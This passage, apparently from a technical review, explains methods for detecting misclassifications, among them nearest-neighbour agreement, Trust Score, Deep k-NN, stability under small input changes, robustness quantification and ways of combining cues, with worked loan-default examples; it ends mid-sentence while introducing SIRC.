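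Class imbalance makes a large *k* more harmful for rare labels. Suppose only half of an applicant's neighbours are truly comparable and the other half resemble a random sample of loans, of which 12% defaulted. If a prediction has a true 0.8 chance of being right, its expected agreement is 0.84 when the predicted label is "repaid" but only 0.46 when it is "defaulted". A detector that ranks by agreement would send far too many "defaulted" predictions for review. Ranking within each predicted label removes this bias, but the ranking then no longer reflects any real difference in error rate between the labels.

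Random label noise shrinks the differences in neighbourhood agreement between inputs. With two classes, if 10% of stored labels are flipped at random, an agreement of 1.0 becomes 0.9 on average and 0.3 becomes 0.34, so the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.56. Real conflicts become harder to detect, but the inputs keep the same order on average, which was not the case when the branch recorded all its written-off loans as "repaid".

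A common refinement gives closer neighbours more weight. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) predicts labels in this way, from a sum over training examples weighted by distance. The corresponding version of agreement is

agreement(x) = (total weight of examples with label ŷ) / (total weight of all examples)

With Gaussian weights, the denominator is the kernel density estimate apart from a constant, so dividing by it removes local support from the agreement score. Suppose the two nearest examples have opposite labels. If they lie one and two bump widths from the input, the nearer one counts about 4.5 times as much as the other. If they lie 10 and 11 widths away, it counts about 36,000 times as much, and agreement is practically 0 or 1 even though neither example is similar to the input. This is a good reason to keep support as a separate cue.

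### Keep the case itself out of the reference set

When developers test a detector on cases that are also in the reference set, each case becomes its own nearest neighbour. Chen and colleagues exclude this self-match. If it were left in, the case's own label would count towards agreement. With *k* = 10, it would add 0.1 when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong. The detector would then seem to find errors partly by using the true labels, which are not available for new applicants.

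Leaving each reference example in the bank during its own neighbour search also distorts the distances, because its nearest neighbour is then itself, at distance zero. With *k* = 1, a threshold based on those distances would be zero, and the detector would flag practically every new input. The bank should also exclude other rows for the same customer, since a renewed loan can reveal nearly as much as the original.

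### Trust Score compares distances to classes

Trust Score replaces the vote among neighbours with a ratio of distances. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) computes it in two steps.

The first step removes possible outliers from each class. The method measures the distance from each example to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same class, with *k* = 10 in the published experiments. It then discards the share α of examples with the largest distances. Jiang and colleagues chose α by cross-validation.

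The second step computes, for a new input,

Trust Score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

Each distance is measured to the closest example left in the class. Suppose the model predicts "repaid", the nearest defaulted loan is 0.6 away and the nearest repaid loan is 1.2 away. The score is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Any score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

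The cleaning matters because a single example can determine the score. If a wrongly labelled "repaid" loan lay 0.3 from the applicant, the score would jump to 2. Such a loan probably sits among defaults and far from most repaid loans, so the filter should remove it, but it would miss a whole cluster of wrongly labelled loans.

The ratio also discards the scale of the distances. Loans at distances 6 and 12 give the same 0.5 as loans at 0.6 and 1.2. For an applicant very far from all past loans, the two distances are almost equal, so the score is close to 1, a middling value that gives no warning. If the applicant's own row were in the reference set and survived the filter, one of the distances would be zero. The score would then be infinite for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one, so the test result would be perfect but would not show how well the score works on new applicants.

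Jiang and colleagues originally tested the Trust Score on five tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier: neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They built the score from a random half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. Across the datasets and classifiers, a low Trust Score identified errors more precisely than low confidence did. It also beat a ratio of distances to the closest and second-closest classes, which ignores the classifier's prediction. On a dataset of digits, the score's advantage over confidence shrank as they trained the network to higher accuracy.

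Trust Score gave little or no improvement over confidence on high-dimensional data such as larger image datasets, and Jiang and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as essentially a negative result. Reducing the features to 20 dimensions made little difference. The experiments also compared ranking by Trust Score with ranking by confidence, so even the tabular results do not show how much Trust Score would add to confidence in a combined detector.

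The paper's theoretical guarantee compares the model with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for every input. It assumes that if an input is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by more than a margin γ, the closer class is more probable. Under this assumption and given enough data, the model disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier when the score is below about 1 − γ and agrees with it when the score is above about 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.2, the cut-offs are about 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem does not cover scores between them.

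A prediction that agrees with the best possible classifier can still be wrong, because even that classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap. Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem guarantees only the detection of unreasonable decisions, not of misclassifications.

Estimating each class's dense region accurately can take a lot of data. The error includes a term proportional to *n*^(−1/(2*d*)). If the data lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, *d* is the dimension of that surface, not the number of columns. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data when *d* is 2 and about a million times as much when *d* is 10.

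*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) keeps more information than a single ratio by combining the input's similarities to several neighbours in every class with the classifier's full output.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors checks every layer

A neural network computes a new representation of its input at each layer, and an input can have different neighbours in each one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search all of them. The method, DkNN for short, works as follows:

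1. Run the training data through the network and store every example's output at every layer.
2. Run the new input through the network and find its *k* nearest training examples at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used *k* = 75.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compute the same count for a calibration set of held-out examples, using their true labels.
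5. For each possible label, find the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as large as the input's. This share is the label's empirical *p*-value.

DkNN predicts the label with the largest *p*-value, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Its "confidence" is 1 minus the second-largest *p*-value and is unrelated to the softmax probability.

Suppose DkNN finds 225 neighbours across the three layers of a loan network. At successive layers, 40, 20 and 5 neighbours disagree with "repaid", so its nonconformity is 65. The nonconformity of "defaulted" is 160. If 90 of 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 65 or more, the credibility of "repaid" is 0.12. If only three have 160 or more, the *p*-value of "defaulted" is 0.004. DkNN's confidence is then 1 − 0.004 = 0.996 despite the low credibility, because "repaid" fits the training data poorly but "defaulted"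 fits even worse.

A credibility of 0.12 means that about 12% of ordinary examples have neighbours that disagree with their true label at least as much as this input's neighbours disagree with its predicted label. It is not a 12% chance that the prediction is right. DkNN is also a classifier itself, and its label can differ from the network's. A detector that keeps the network's predictions would use the *p*-value of the network's label.

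Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, where its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. On unfamiliar inputs, average credibility was lower than average softmax confidence. The averages were 6% and 33% when the digit model was given images of letters, and 15% and 52% when the house-number model was given CIFAR-10 photographs.

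Low credibility on unfamiliar images is desirable, but these averages do not measure how well credibility separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Credibility was also more spread out on ordinary test images, where softmax confidence was almost always above 0.8. A score that is lower everywhere does not necessarily separate the two groups any better.

Papernot and McDaniel give more direct evidence that the earlier layers help. They slightly altered house-number images to fool the network. Against one attack, the network's accuracy was 4.7% and DkNN's was 80.5%, because many neighbours at the early layers still carried the true label. Against another, DkNN's accuracy was only 17.9%.

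Lehmann and Ebner point out that DkNN is slow because it needs a neighbour search for each prediction. Searching at only one layer takes less computation, and Sun and colleagues note that approximate methods can search billions of stored vectors in milliseconds.

### When neighbours repeat the model's mistake

Neighbours from the last layer before the classifier provide the least independent evidence about a prediction. Training arranges that layer's features so that examples with different labels are easy to separate. When the network wrongly predicts that an applicant will repay, it has usually placed the applicant among loans that were repaid, so the neighbours' labels match the wrong prediction.

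If a network fits its training labels perfectly, neighbours close enough to an applicant always have the label it predicts for that applicant. The logit gap between "repaid" and "defaulted" is a linear function of the feature vector, so moving a distance δ changes the gap by at most a constant times δ. Suppose the constant is 2, the applicant's gap is 2.44 and all ten neighbours lie within a distance of 1. Every neighbour then has a gap of at least 0.44, so the network predicts "repaid" for all of them. Because the network fits its training labels perfectly, all ten are labelled "repaid". Agreement is then 1 whether or not the applicant repays, and an agreement of 0.3, like loan B's, is impossible.

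Papernot and McDaniel give an example of how learned similarity can mislead. An image network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The nearest training images in that class showed basketball players with a similar-looking ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in the new class showed tennis players on green backgrounds. A person can see at once why these neighbours are poor evidence, which is a reason to show them to the reviewer.

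One remedy is to take the reference examples from held-out data, whose labels the network has not fitted. In the calculation above, the network would still predict "repaid" for all ten neighbours, so agreement would be the share of these similar held-out cases that it got right. This is close to what a detector needs. But there are usually fewer held-out examples, so the neighbours are further away.

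Another option is to use a representation that depends less on the labels, such as an earlier layer or the features of a network trained for a different task. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between layers in their image experiments, but all the layers they compared were close to the output. In early layers, two images may be neighbours only because they have similar colours or backgrounds. For loans, the bank can measure distance in the original columns, as long as it chooses and scales them carefully.

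## When does stability under small input changes reveal an error?

Unlike a neighbour search, a stability check needs no stored examples, but it does need altered copies of the input that keep the true label, and these can be hard to make.

### Choosing changes that preserve the true label

Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to images: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. To check that the original labels were still correct, they used a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to classify 360 altered photographs. It assigned every photograph its original class. No person repeated the check, and the check did not include the retinal scans they also studied.

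The size of a change in pixel values is a poor guide to how many predictions it flips. On CIFAR-10, the brightness change altered pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it flipped only 2.8% of predictions, compared with 21.7% for compression. On the retinal scans, which are only 28 pixels wide, the 2° rotation changed no pixels, so no prediction could flip, and this slightly inflated the stability scores.

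Some changes that don't alter an image's label for a human viewer still cause a network to misclassify it. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, averaged predictions over 50 altered copies of small medical images, using flips, rotations of up to 15°, crops, blur and colour changes. Accuracy fell for 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop was from 87% to 55%, for a network that classified bowel-tissue images. For the convolutional networks, a single altered copy caused a sharp drop, and averaging more copies recovered only part of it, so the alterations seem to have biased the predictions in a consistent direction. Medeiros attributes the drop to the low resolution, the fine textures that distinguish the classes, and layers that rescale internal values using averages from unaltered training images. A stability check with these alterations would probably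 flag many correct predictions as unreliable.

Loan applications have no equivalent of a small rotation. The bank could add noise to the numeric columns, but independent noise can produce unlikely combinations of income and debt. Cenacchi and colleagues instead mix each row with a nearby training row:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λn

Here n is the neighbour's row and λ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If an applicant earns £40,000 and a neighbour earns £50,000, mixing at λ = 0.2 gives an income of £42,000. The altered rows should look more realistic, but the change is larger when the neighbour is further away, so stability partly measures local support. The row's true label is also less likely to remain correct after mixing if the neighbour has a different label.

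### Disagreement and averaging are different uses of the same passes

Suppose the bank makes four altered copies of the application whose prediction had a confidence of 0.92. The model gives the copies repayment probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.45, so it predicts "defaulted" for the last one, with a confidence of 0.55.

Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label, here 3/4. The mean confidence change is the average absolute difference between the original confidence and each copy's, here (0.02 + 0.07 + 0.32 + 0.37)/4 = 0.195. Kalita and Singh average label stability with 1 minus the mean confidence change to get a consistency score, which is 0.78 for this applicant.

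Kalita and Singh's measure of confidence change can miss a flip. If a copy went from "repaid" at 0.92 to "defaulted" at 0.92, the measured change would be zero. Cenacchi and colleagues track the probability of one fixed class, so they would record a change of 0.84. This difference may not matter much in practice, because Kalita and Singh also tried tracking the originally predicted class and found no improvement in error detection.

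The bank can also average the four repayment probabilities and use the result, 0.70, as a new confidence value. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on labelling every pixel of an image, computes both kinds of score from the same six flipped and rotated copies. The variance across copies measures disagreement, and the entropy of the average prediction measures how uncertain the model is overall.

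Disagreement between altered copies of an input ignores how high their probabilities are. If every copy of a loan applicant has a repayment probability of 0.55, the prediction looks perfectly stable, but the average is still only 0.55. Averaging the probabilities keeps that information and cancels some accidental variation, such as the effect of exactly where an object falls on the pixel grid. Kalita and Singh saw an extreme case of high stability with low confidence in a network whose final layer had only 50 training steps. Its accuracy was 0.79 and its average confidence was 0.26, but its consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the 0.955 of a fully trained version.

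Averaging predictions over altered copies of an input can also help conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels designed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports that this averaging made the sets 14% smaller on average under distribution shift, without making them miss the true label more often. The paper attributes the gain to an effect that leaves the maximum probability unchanged, so smaller sets do not imply that confidence ranks errors any better.

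Models that sample their answers need a further control, because they can give different answers to the same input. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (Vohra, Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested four vision-language models on medical images in six colour scales, using questions whose answers did not depend on colour. It also tested them on the plain grey image six times. When the task was to count cell nuclei, two of the models gave mostly different counts for the same grey image. Without the repeats, these models would have looked extremely sensitive to colour.

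Vohra and colleagues separate variation due to colour from variation among repeats by taking the entropy of the answers pooled over all colour scales and subtracting the average entropy within each scale. If a model always answers "yes" under three scales and "no" under the other three, the result is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. If it answers "yes" half the time under every scale, the result is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Disagreement across colours was reliably better at detecting errors than disagreement among repeats in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Checks that paraphrase a prompt instead of recolouring an image need the same control.

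### A flip needs a small margin or a large displacement

Kalita and Singh prove a simple inequality that explains much of what stability can and cannot add to confidence. Let γ be the clean logit margin, meaning the gap between the two largest logits for the unaltered input. Let Δ be the logit displacement, which is the list of changes in the logits when the input is altered, and let ‖Δ‖ be its Euclidean length. If the alteration flips the label, then

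γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

To prove it, call the original label class 1 and the new label class 2, with clean logits z₁ and z₂.

1. Before the alteration, class 1 leads every other class by at least γ, so z₁ − z₂ ≥ γ.
2. After it, class 2 has caught up or overtaken, so z₂ + Δ₂ ≥ z₁ + Δ₁.
3. Rearranging gives γ ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ Δ₂ − Δ₁ ≤ |Δ₁| + |Δ₂|.
4. For any two numbers, (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)² ≤ 2(Δ₁² + Δ₂²), because the right side minus the left is (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|)². Taking square roots gives |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

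The predicted label for the applicant with a margin of 2.44 can therefore change only if the displacement is at least 2.44/√2, or about 1.73. A displacement of this size reduces the margin to zero if the "repaid" logit falls by 1.22 and the "defaulted" logit rises by 1.22. A large displacement does not always change the label. If both logits rise by 5, the displacement is about 7.1 but the margin stays the same.

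### When stability adds nothing to the logits

The clean output already contains the margin, so only the displacement can supply new information. Label stability and confidence change can both be calculated from the clean logits and the displacements. Suppose that, among inputs with the same clean logits, displacements follow the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong. Then the stability measures must also follow the same distribution for right and wrong predictions, and

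P(correct | logits, stability measures) = P(correct | logits)

The best possible AUROC comes from ranking predictions by their true probability of being correct, given the available information. Under this condition, the stability measures don't change that probability, so they cannot improve the best ranking.

Suppose the model is right about 92% of applicants with a particular set of logits. If a small change in income flips 10% of both the correct and the wrong predictions, an original prediction that flips still has a 92% chance of being right. If the change flips 10% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 0.092/(0.092 + 0.032), or about 74%.

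The condition concerns the full set of logits, but most detectors use much less. If stability improves on the maximum softmax probability, it may be because it recovers information that the other logits already contain. In that case, a detector that used all the logits could get the same benefit without extra passes.

### A certificate that the label will not flip

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to certify predictions without altering the new input at all. They run their six alterations on 1,000 calibration images, which need no labels, and record for each image

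R = √2 × (largest displacement over the six alterations)

For an error level β of 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest value of R. A new prediction receives a certificate if its clean margin exceeds that threshold.

If an alteration flips a certified prediction, the inequality implies that the new image's R is at least as large as its margin, and so above the threshold. R exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time when the new image and the calibration images come from the same distribution. The certificate covers only those six alterations at those strengths.

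The 5% limit applies to the share of all images that receive a certificate and then flip, not to the share of certified images that flip. In 84 runs with frozen networks, about 23% of images received a certificate at this level, so the guarantee alone would allow more than a fifth of the certified images to flip. In practice, only about two in 10,000 of all images were certified and then flipped, and no run exceeded the limit. The certificate covered 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks, but 63.5% of images in STL-10, another set of photographs, for transformers, a different network design.

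A certified label can still be wrong, like any other stable prediction. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest, but any high threshold on the margin would tend to produce a similar gap. The calibration step sets the threshold without changing the order of the predictions.

### Stability trails confidence on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh compared stability with confidence in 201 evaluations, using three random seeds for each configuration. The images came from CIFAR-10, STL-10, a set of outdoor scenes and a set of retinal scans. For the "frozen" networks, they kept features learned from a large general photo collection and trained only the final layer. The "natively trained" networks learned all their layers on CIFAR-10. They scored 1,000 images in each run. The table shows the average AUROC for finding errors.

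| Models | Runs | Maximum softmax probability | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Natively trained CIFAR-10 networks | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
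| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | not reported | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score performed worse than confidence in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the gap was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The check needs seven passes through the network instead of one, and took 8 to 15 times as long. On the natively trained networks, raising all six alterations from the mildest level to the strongest lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

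A cue that does worse than confidence alone could still add to it, so the more useful results hold confidence roughly fixed. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, almost exactly chance, while the margin scored 0.773. Each run had only about 600 such images and 15 errors, so individual runs are noisy. Ties probably explain part of label stability's poor result, because six alterations allow only seven possible values and most high-confidence predictions presumably keep their label every time. The consistency score, which also uses confidence changes, reached 0.692. But adding label stability to a model that already used confidence and the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.001, and adding confidence changes as well lowered it by 0.001.

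Kalita and Singh tested the redundancy condition more directly by sorting each run's images into ten groups by margin and checking whether, within each group, wrong predictions had larger displacements than correct ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of 84 runs. Small alterations moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and the margin largely determined which labels flipped. This is good evidence that these stability scores are redundant on ordinary images. However, the test holds only the margin fixed, not all the logits, and uses only the average size of the displacements, so a more detailed measure of how the logits move might still add information.

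Averaging confidence over altered copies of an input did better than measuring disagreement. On the natively trained networks, average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. The consistency score used different alterations, which could explain some of averaging's advantage over it. The comparison is fairer on the mixed set of architectures, where Kalita and Singh computed both average confidence and label agreement from the flipped and shifted copies. Averaging scored 0.865 and agreement 0.742, but averaging only matched ordinary confidence. The improvement on natively trained networks is encouraging, but it won't necessarily carry over to other models, and the results on small medical images show that averaging can make error detection considerably worse.

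### Noise and deliberate attacks are exceptions

The redundancy argument can fail when something has corrupted the clean output. Two noisy photographs may have the same logits, one because the network recognised the object and the other because the noise happened to resemble another class. Blurring removes some of the noise, so the second prediction is more likely to change.

Kalita and Singh found this pattern on versions of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence (0.828 against 0.835). But on the four kinds of noise, the consistency score was 0.05 to 0.11 better than the margin, and a score based on blur alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. On blurred images, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. Stability added most on the corruptions where confidence most exceeded accuracy.

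These gains are difficult to use in practice. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on labelled examples of the same noise, adding stability raised its AUROC by 0.13. The gain was 0.067 when the training examples had other kinds of noise, 0.009 when they were all clean images, and 0.002 when they had only corruptions other than noise. When they held out blur instead of noise, adding stability lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The stability scores contained useful evidence about noisy images, but a detector trained on other data apparently gave them the wrong weight.

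Attacked inputs are the other exception. An attacker can make tiny changes to an image's pixels that push the network towards a wrong label, often with very high confidence. When pixels changed by at most 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, while low confidence reached only 0.37, which is worse than chance. Kalita and Singh had predicted in advance that consistency would do better than low confidence here, and it did in all 42 runs. An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it by also making the wrong prediction stable.

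Even here, movement of the feature vector under the same six alterations was a better score than consistency, reaching 0.91. This suggests that the predicted labels and probabilities leave out useful evidence. A score with an AUROC far below 0.5 can also be informative if it is reversed. When Kalita and Singh allowed changes of up to 8 steps, low confidence scored 0.023, so treating high confidence as suspicious would have scored 0.977, well above the consistency score's 0.73. That rule would not help in ordinary use because it would flag the predictions that are most likely to be right.

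### Why many retinal errors were stable

On the retinal scans, the frozen convolutional networks were right only 62% to 65% of the time, but their average label stability was between 0.91 and 0.93.

Class frequencies explain part of this. In the training data, 47% of scans were normal and 8% showed drusen (deposits beneath the retina), whereas the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. Training on the uneven data biases a network towards "normal" over "drusen" by about log(0.472/0.080), or 1.8 on the logit scale. If a scan's appearance fits both classes equally well, the network will predict "normal" with a margin of about 1.8. The flip inequality requires a displacement of about 1.3 to change that label, and a slight blur does not remove the bias. One frozen network found only 12% of the drusen cases.

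Kalita and Singh corrected the logits for the difference in class frequencies, using the Bayes' rule adjustment described earlier. Across 33 runs, the average share of drusen cases found rose from 14% to 53%. The gap between accuracy and the average consistency score narrowed by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. This correction used the true test frequencies. With frequencies estimated from unlabelled scans, the gap narrowed only to −0.224.

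One experiment tested whether class frequencies can cause stable errors by training a CIFAR-10 network with 98% of the bird and cat images removed. The network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in a balanced test set, but label stability for those classes was still 0.82. The gap went from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting the frequencies raised it to −0.083.

The gap is a crude measure, because it equals average instability minus the error rate. It is negative whenever the error rate is higher than the instability, as it was for every frozen network in the study. A substantial part of the gap on the retinal scans is still unexplained. Features learned from ordinary photographs are unlikely to be the whole reason, because a network trained only on retinal scans had a gap of −0.206.

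### How wrong could the model be before the label changed?

Robustness quantification keeps the input fixed and alters the model. *Robustness quantification* (2025) defines a prediction's robustness as the smallest change to the model's probabilities that would alter the predicted label. Robustness therefore measures how wrong the model could be without affecting the label, whereas uncertainty measures estimate how wrong it may be. Detavernier and De Bock (*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026) argue that this helps under distribution shift, because nobody can measure a shift without labelled data from the new setting.

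One version applies to generative classifiers, which model how often each combination of features occurs with each label. It replaces a share ε of the model's distribution with any other distribution. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on this applicant's exact row with the runner-up label. If D is the difference between the joint probabilities of the row with the two labels, the label changes when ε = (1 − ε)D, which gives

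robustness = D/(1 + D)

A joint probability is the probability of the row multiplied by the probability of the label given that row. Suppose two applicants have the same confidence of 0.92, but the model gives one applicant's row a probability of 1 in 100 and the other's 1 in 10,000. Their values of D are 0.0084 and 0.000084, so the prediction for the more unusual applicant is about 100 times less robust by this measure. D therefore combines the margin with something close to local support.

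Another version changes the model's parameters but keeps its structure. The smallest change at which the label is no longer secure usually has no simple formula, so *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) searches for it numerically.

Detavernier and De Bock compared both versions with six uncertainty measures on 14 small tabular datasets. They rejected predictions in order, starting with the least reliable, and scored each measure by the average accuracy of the predictions that remained. For naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, the parameter-based measure came first on six datasets. With only 50 training rows and a 20% chance of corrupting each training value, it came first on nine. The measure based on joint probabilities usually did worse, perhaps because it varies more with how common a row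 is than with the margin.

Counting wins exaggerates some very small differences, and many of the datasets had fewer than 300 test rows. But robustness did seem to contain some separate information. On eight of the 14 datasets, a weighted average of the naive Bayes rankings by joint-probability robustness and by an entropy measure beat both rankings, though never by more than 0.015.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the idea to any classifier that outputs class probabilities. They limit how much the odds between any two events can change, and obtain

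robustness = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest class probabilities. For the applicant with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, this is 0.91. With a softmax output, p₂/p₁ equals *e*^(−γ), so the robustness is 1 − *e*^(−γ) and gives exactly the same ranking as the logit margin. For a neural network, then, this version is a new interpretation of the margin and adds no evidence to it.

Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first. But temperature scaling would not change this ranking, even with three or more classes.

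## How are several cues combined into one score?

Suppose an applicant's prediction has a confidence of 0.92, the tenth-nearest past loan is at a distance of 3.1, and the label changes for one of four altered copies, a flip rate of 0.25. These numbers are on different scales, and high confidence is reassuring while a large distance or flip rate is not. If the bank added the distance to the flip rate and subtracted the confidence, the result would mostly reflect the distance, because distances can vary by several units between applicants while the other two can't vary by more than 1.

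### Converting cues to percentiles

Shin and Kim put cues on a common scale by comparing each value with those of held-out cases that the classifier got right:

percentile = share of correct held-out predictions that look at least as suspicious

Suppose the bank has 1,000 such predictions. If 300 of them have a confidence of 0.92 or less, the applicant's confidence percentile is 0.30. If 40 have a distance of 3.1 or more, the support percentile is 0.04. For every cue, a low percentile now means that the value is unusual for a correct prediction. Like a quantile threshold on distance, a cut-off of 0.05 will flag about 5% of correct predictions on similar data.

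The conversion loses some detail. An applicant further away than all 1,000 reference cases gets a percentile of zero, which has no logarithm. Adding 1 to both the count and the total gives 1/1,001 instead, but every applicant beyond the furthest reference case still gets the same score, however unusual they are. Label stability takes only a few values, so a small change can shift its percentile a lot. If 85% of correct predictions never flip, they all have a percentile of 1, and a single flip lowers it to 0.15.

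A percentile also ignores how common a value is among errors. Suppose 4% of correct predictions and 20% of errors have a distance of 3.1 or more, while 4% of each group are for applicants born on the first of the month. Both values have a percentile of 0.04, but only the distance is evidence of an error. The best possible ranking sorts predictions by how many times more often their combination of cue values occurs among errors than among correct predictions. Each combination rule is an attempt to approximate this ratio under different assumptions.

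### Flagging on any cue or on all of them

The any-cue rule flags a prediction if at least one cue crosses its threshold. This suits errors that only one cue can detect, but each added cue brings more false alarms. If three independent cues each flag 5% of correct predictions, a correct prediction has a 0.95³ = 0.857 chance of not being flagged, so the rule flags 14.3% of them. With four cues, it would flag 18.5%. For a bank with 920 correct predictions a week, three cues would produce about 131 false alarms instead of the 46 from a single cue, far more than the 50 files its officers can read.

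Lowering each cue's threshold from 5% to about 1.7% brings the combined false-alarm rate for three cues back to 5%, but each cue then catches fewer errors. The combined rate also depends on how often the cues flag the same correct predictions. With each threshold at 5%, it ranges from 5% for complete overlap to 15% for none.

The all-cue rule flags a prediction only if every cue crosses its threshold. If three independent cues each flag 5% of correct predictions, the rule would flag one correct prediction in 8,000. However, if each cue independently detects half of the errors, the rule detects only 12.5% of them, compared with 87.5% for the any-cue rule. If low confidence is one of the cues and its threshold is below 0.90, the all-cue rule misses every error with a confidence of 0.90 or more.

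Both rules give a yes or no, but the bank needs a ranking to choose which predictions to review within its budget. It can sort predictions by their smallest percentile for the any-cue rule, or by their largest for the all-cue rule.

### Adding or multiplying the evidence

In a weighted sum, strong evidence from one cue can make up for weak evidence from another. Someone has to choose the weights, and Cenacchi and colleagues set those of the six terms in their fixed sum by hand to express an order of priority. A sum assumes that a given change in one cue always counts the same, whatever the other cues show. This suits percentiles poorly, because a drop from 0.05 to 0.001, which is a change from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, counts the same as a drop from 0.55 to 0.501, which hardly matters.

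Multiplying the percentiles gives more weight to very small values. Each percentile is a *p*-value, and Ronald Fisher's method combines *p*-values by multiplying them, or equivalently by adding their logarithms. If two cues are independent among correct predictions, the share of correct predictions with a product of *t* or less is *t*(1 − ln *t*). For example, percentiles of 0.50 and 0.01 have a product of 0.005, and only 3.1% of correct predictions would have a product that low.

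The 3.1% figure assumes that the two cues are independent, which is a strong assumption. If they were copies of each other, 7.1% of correct predictions would have a product of 0.005 or less, so the 3.1% would make the case look more than twice as rare as it is. Copies would also distort the ranking, because the rule would count the same evidence twice. This would partly happen with neighbourhood agreement and distance to the predicted class.

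### Weighted log pooling

Shin and Kim keep the logarithms but give the two cues different weights:

score = *w* ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − *w*) ln(support percentile)

A lower score means a more suspicious prediction. With *w* = 0.5, the ranking is the same as with Fisher's method, which treats both cues as equally informative. Shin and Kim's support cue overlaps with confidence, so they use the score only to rank predictions and don't rely on the formula for independent cues.

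Here are two applicants with a weight of 0.8 on confidence.

| Case | Confidence percentile | Support percentile | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.8 × (−0.693) + 0.2 × (−4.605) | −1.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.8 × (−1.609) + 0.2 × (−0.105) | −1.31 |

B is more suspicious by confidence alone, but the combined score ranks A first because only 1% of correct predictions have support as poor as A's. With this weight, halving the confidence percentile has the same effect as dividing the support percentile by 16, so only a very unusual input can change the order. B would rank first at any weight above about 0.83.

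The result is therefore sensitive to the weight, which Shin and Kim choose from data. They split ordinary validation images in half, find the weight with the highest AUROC on one half and check it on the other. They do this for five random splits and average the results. The chosen weights ranged from 0.70, for the image network whose confidence was worst at ranking its errors, to 0.95. They then keep the weight fixed for shifted images, which avoids tuning on the test data. However, the best weight may differ after a shift, as it seemed to when Kalita and Singh added stability scores on noisy images.

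A separate experiment by Shin and Kim shows how much the combination rule matters. They measured how badly a limited set of directions reproduces an image's feature vector, and converted this reconstruction error to a percentile. Multiplying the percentile by the raw confidence gave an AUROC 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points lower than confidence alone on all four networks they tried. Weighted log pooling of the same signals never lowered the AUROC by more than 2.7 points.

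The likely reason is again a mismatch of scale. Raw confidence is often close to 1, while the percentiles of correct predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the percentile largely determines the product. For example, a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.99 and a percentile of 0.30 scores 0.30, which is lower than the 0.42 scored by a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.60 and a percentile of 0.70.

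### SIRC gives the second score a limited role

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) consider a classifier that should reject both its own errors and inputs from unfamiliar classes. Replacing confidence with a score designed for unfamiliar inputs can make the classifier's errors harder to detect. On a set of photographs in 200 classes, a score computed from the logits separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than confidence did, but only because it gave wrong predictions scores closer to those of correct ones.

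Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), keeps confidence as the main score and adds a second one:

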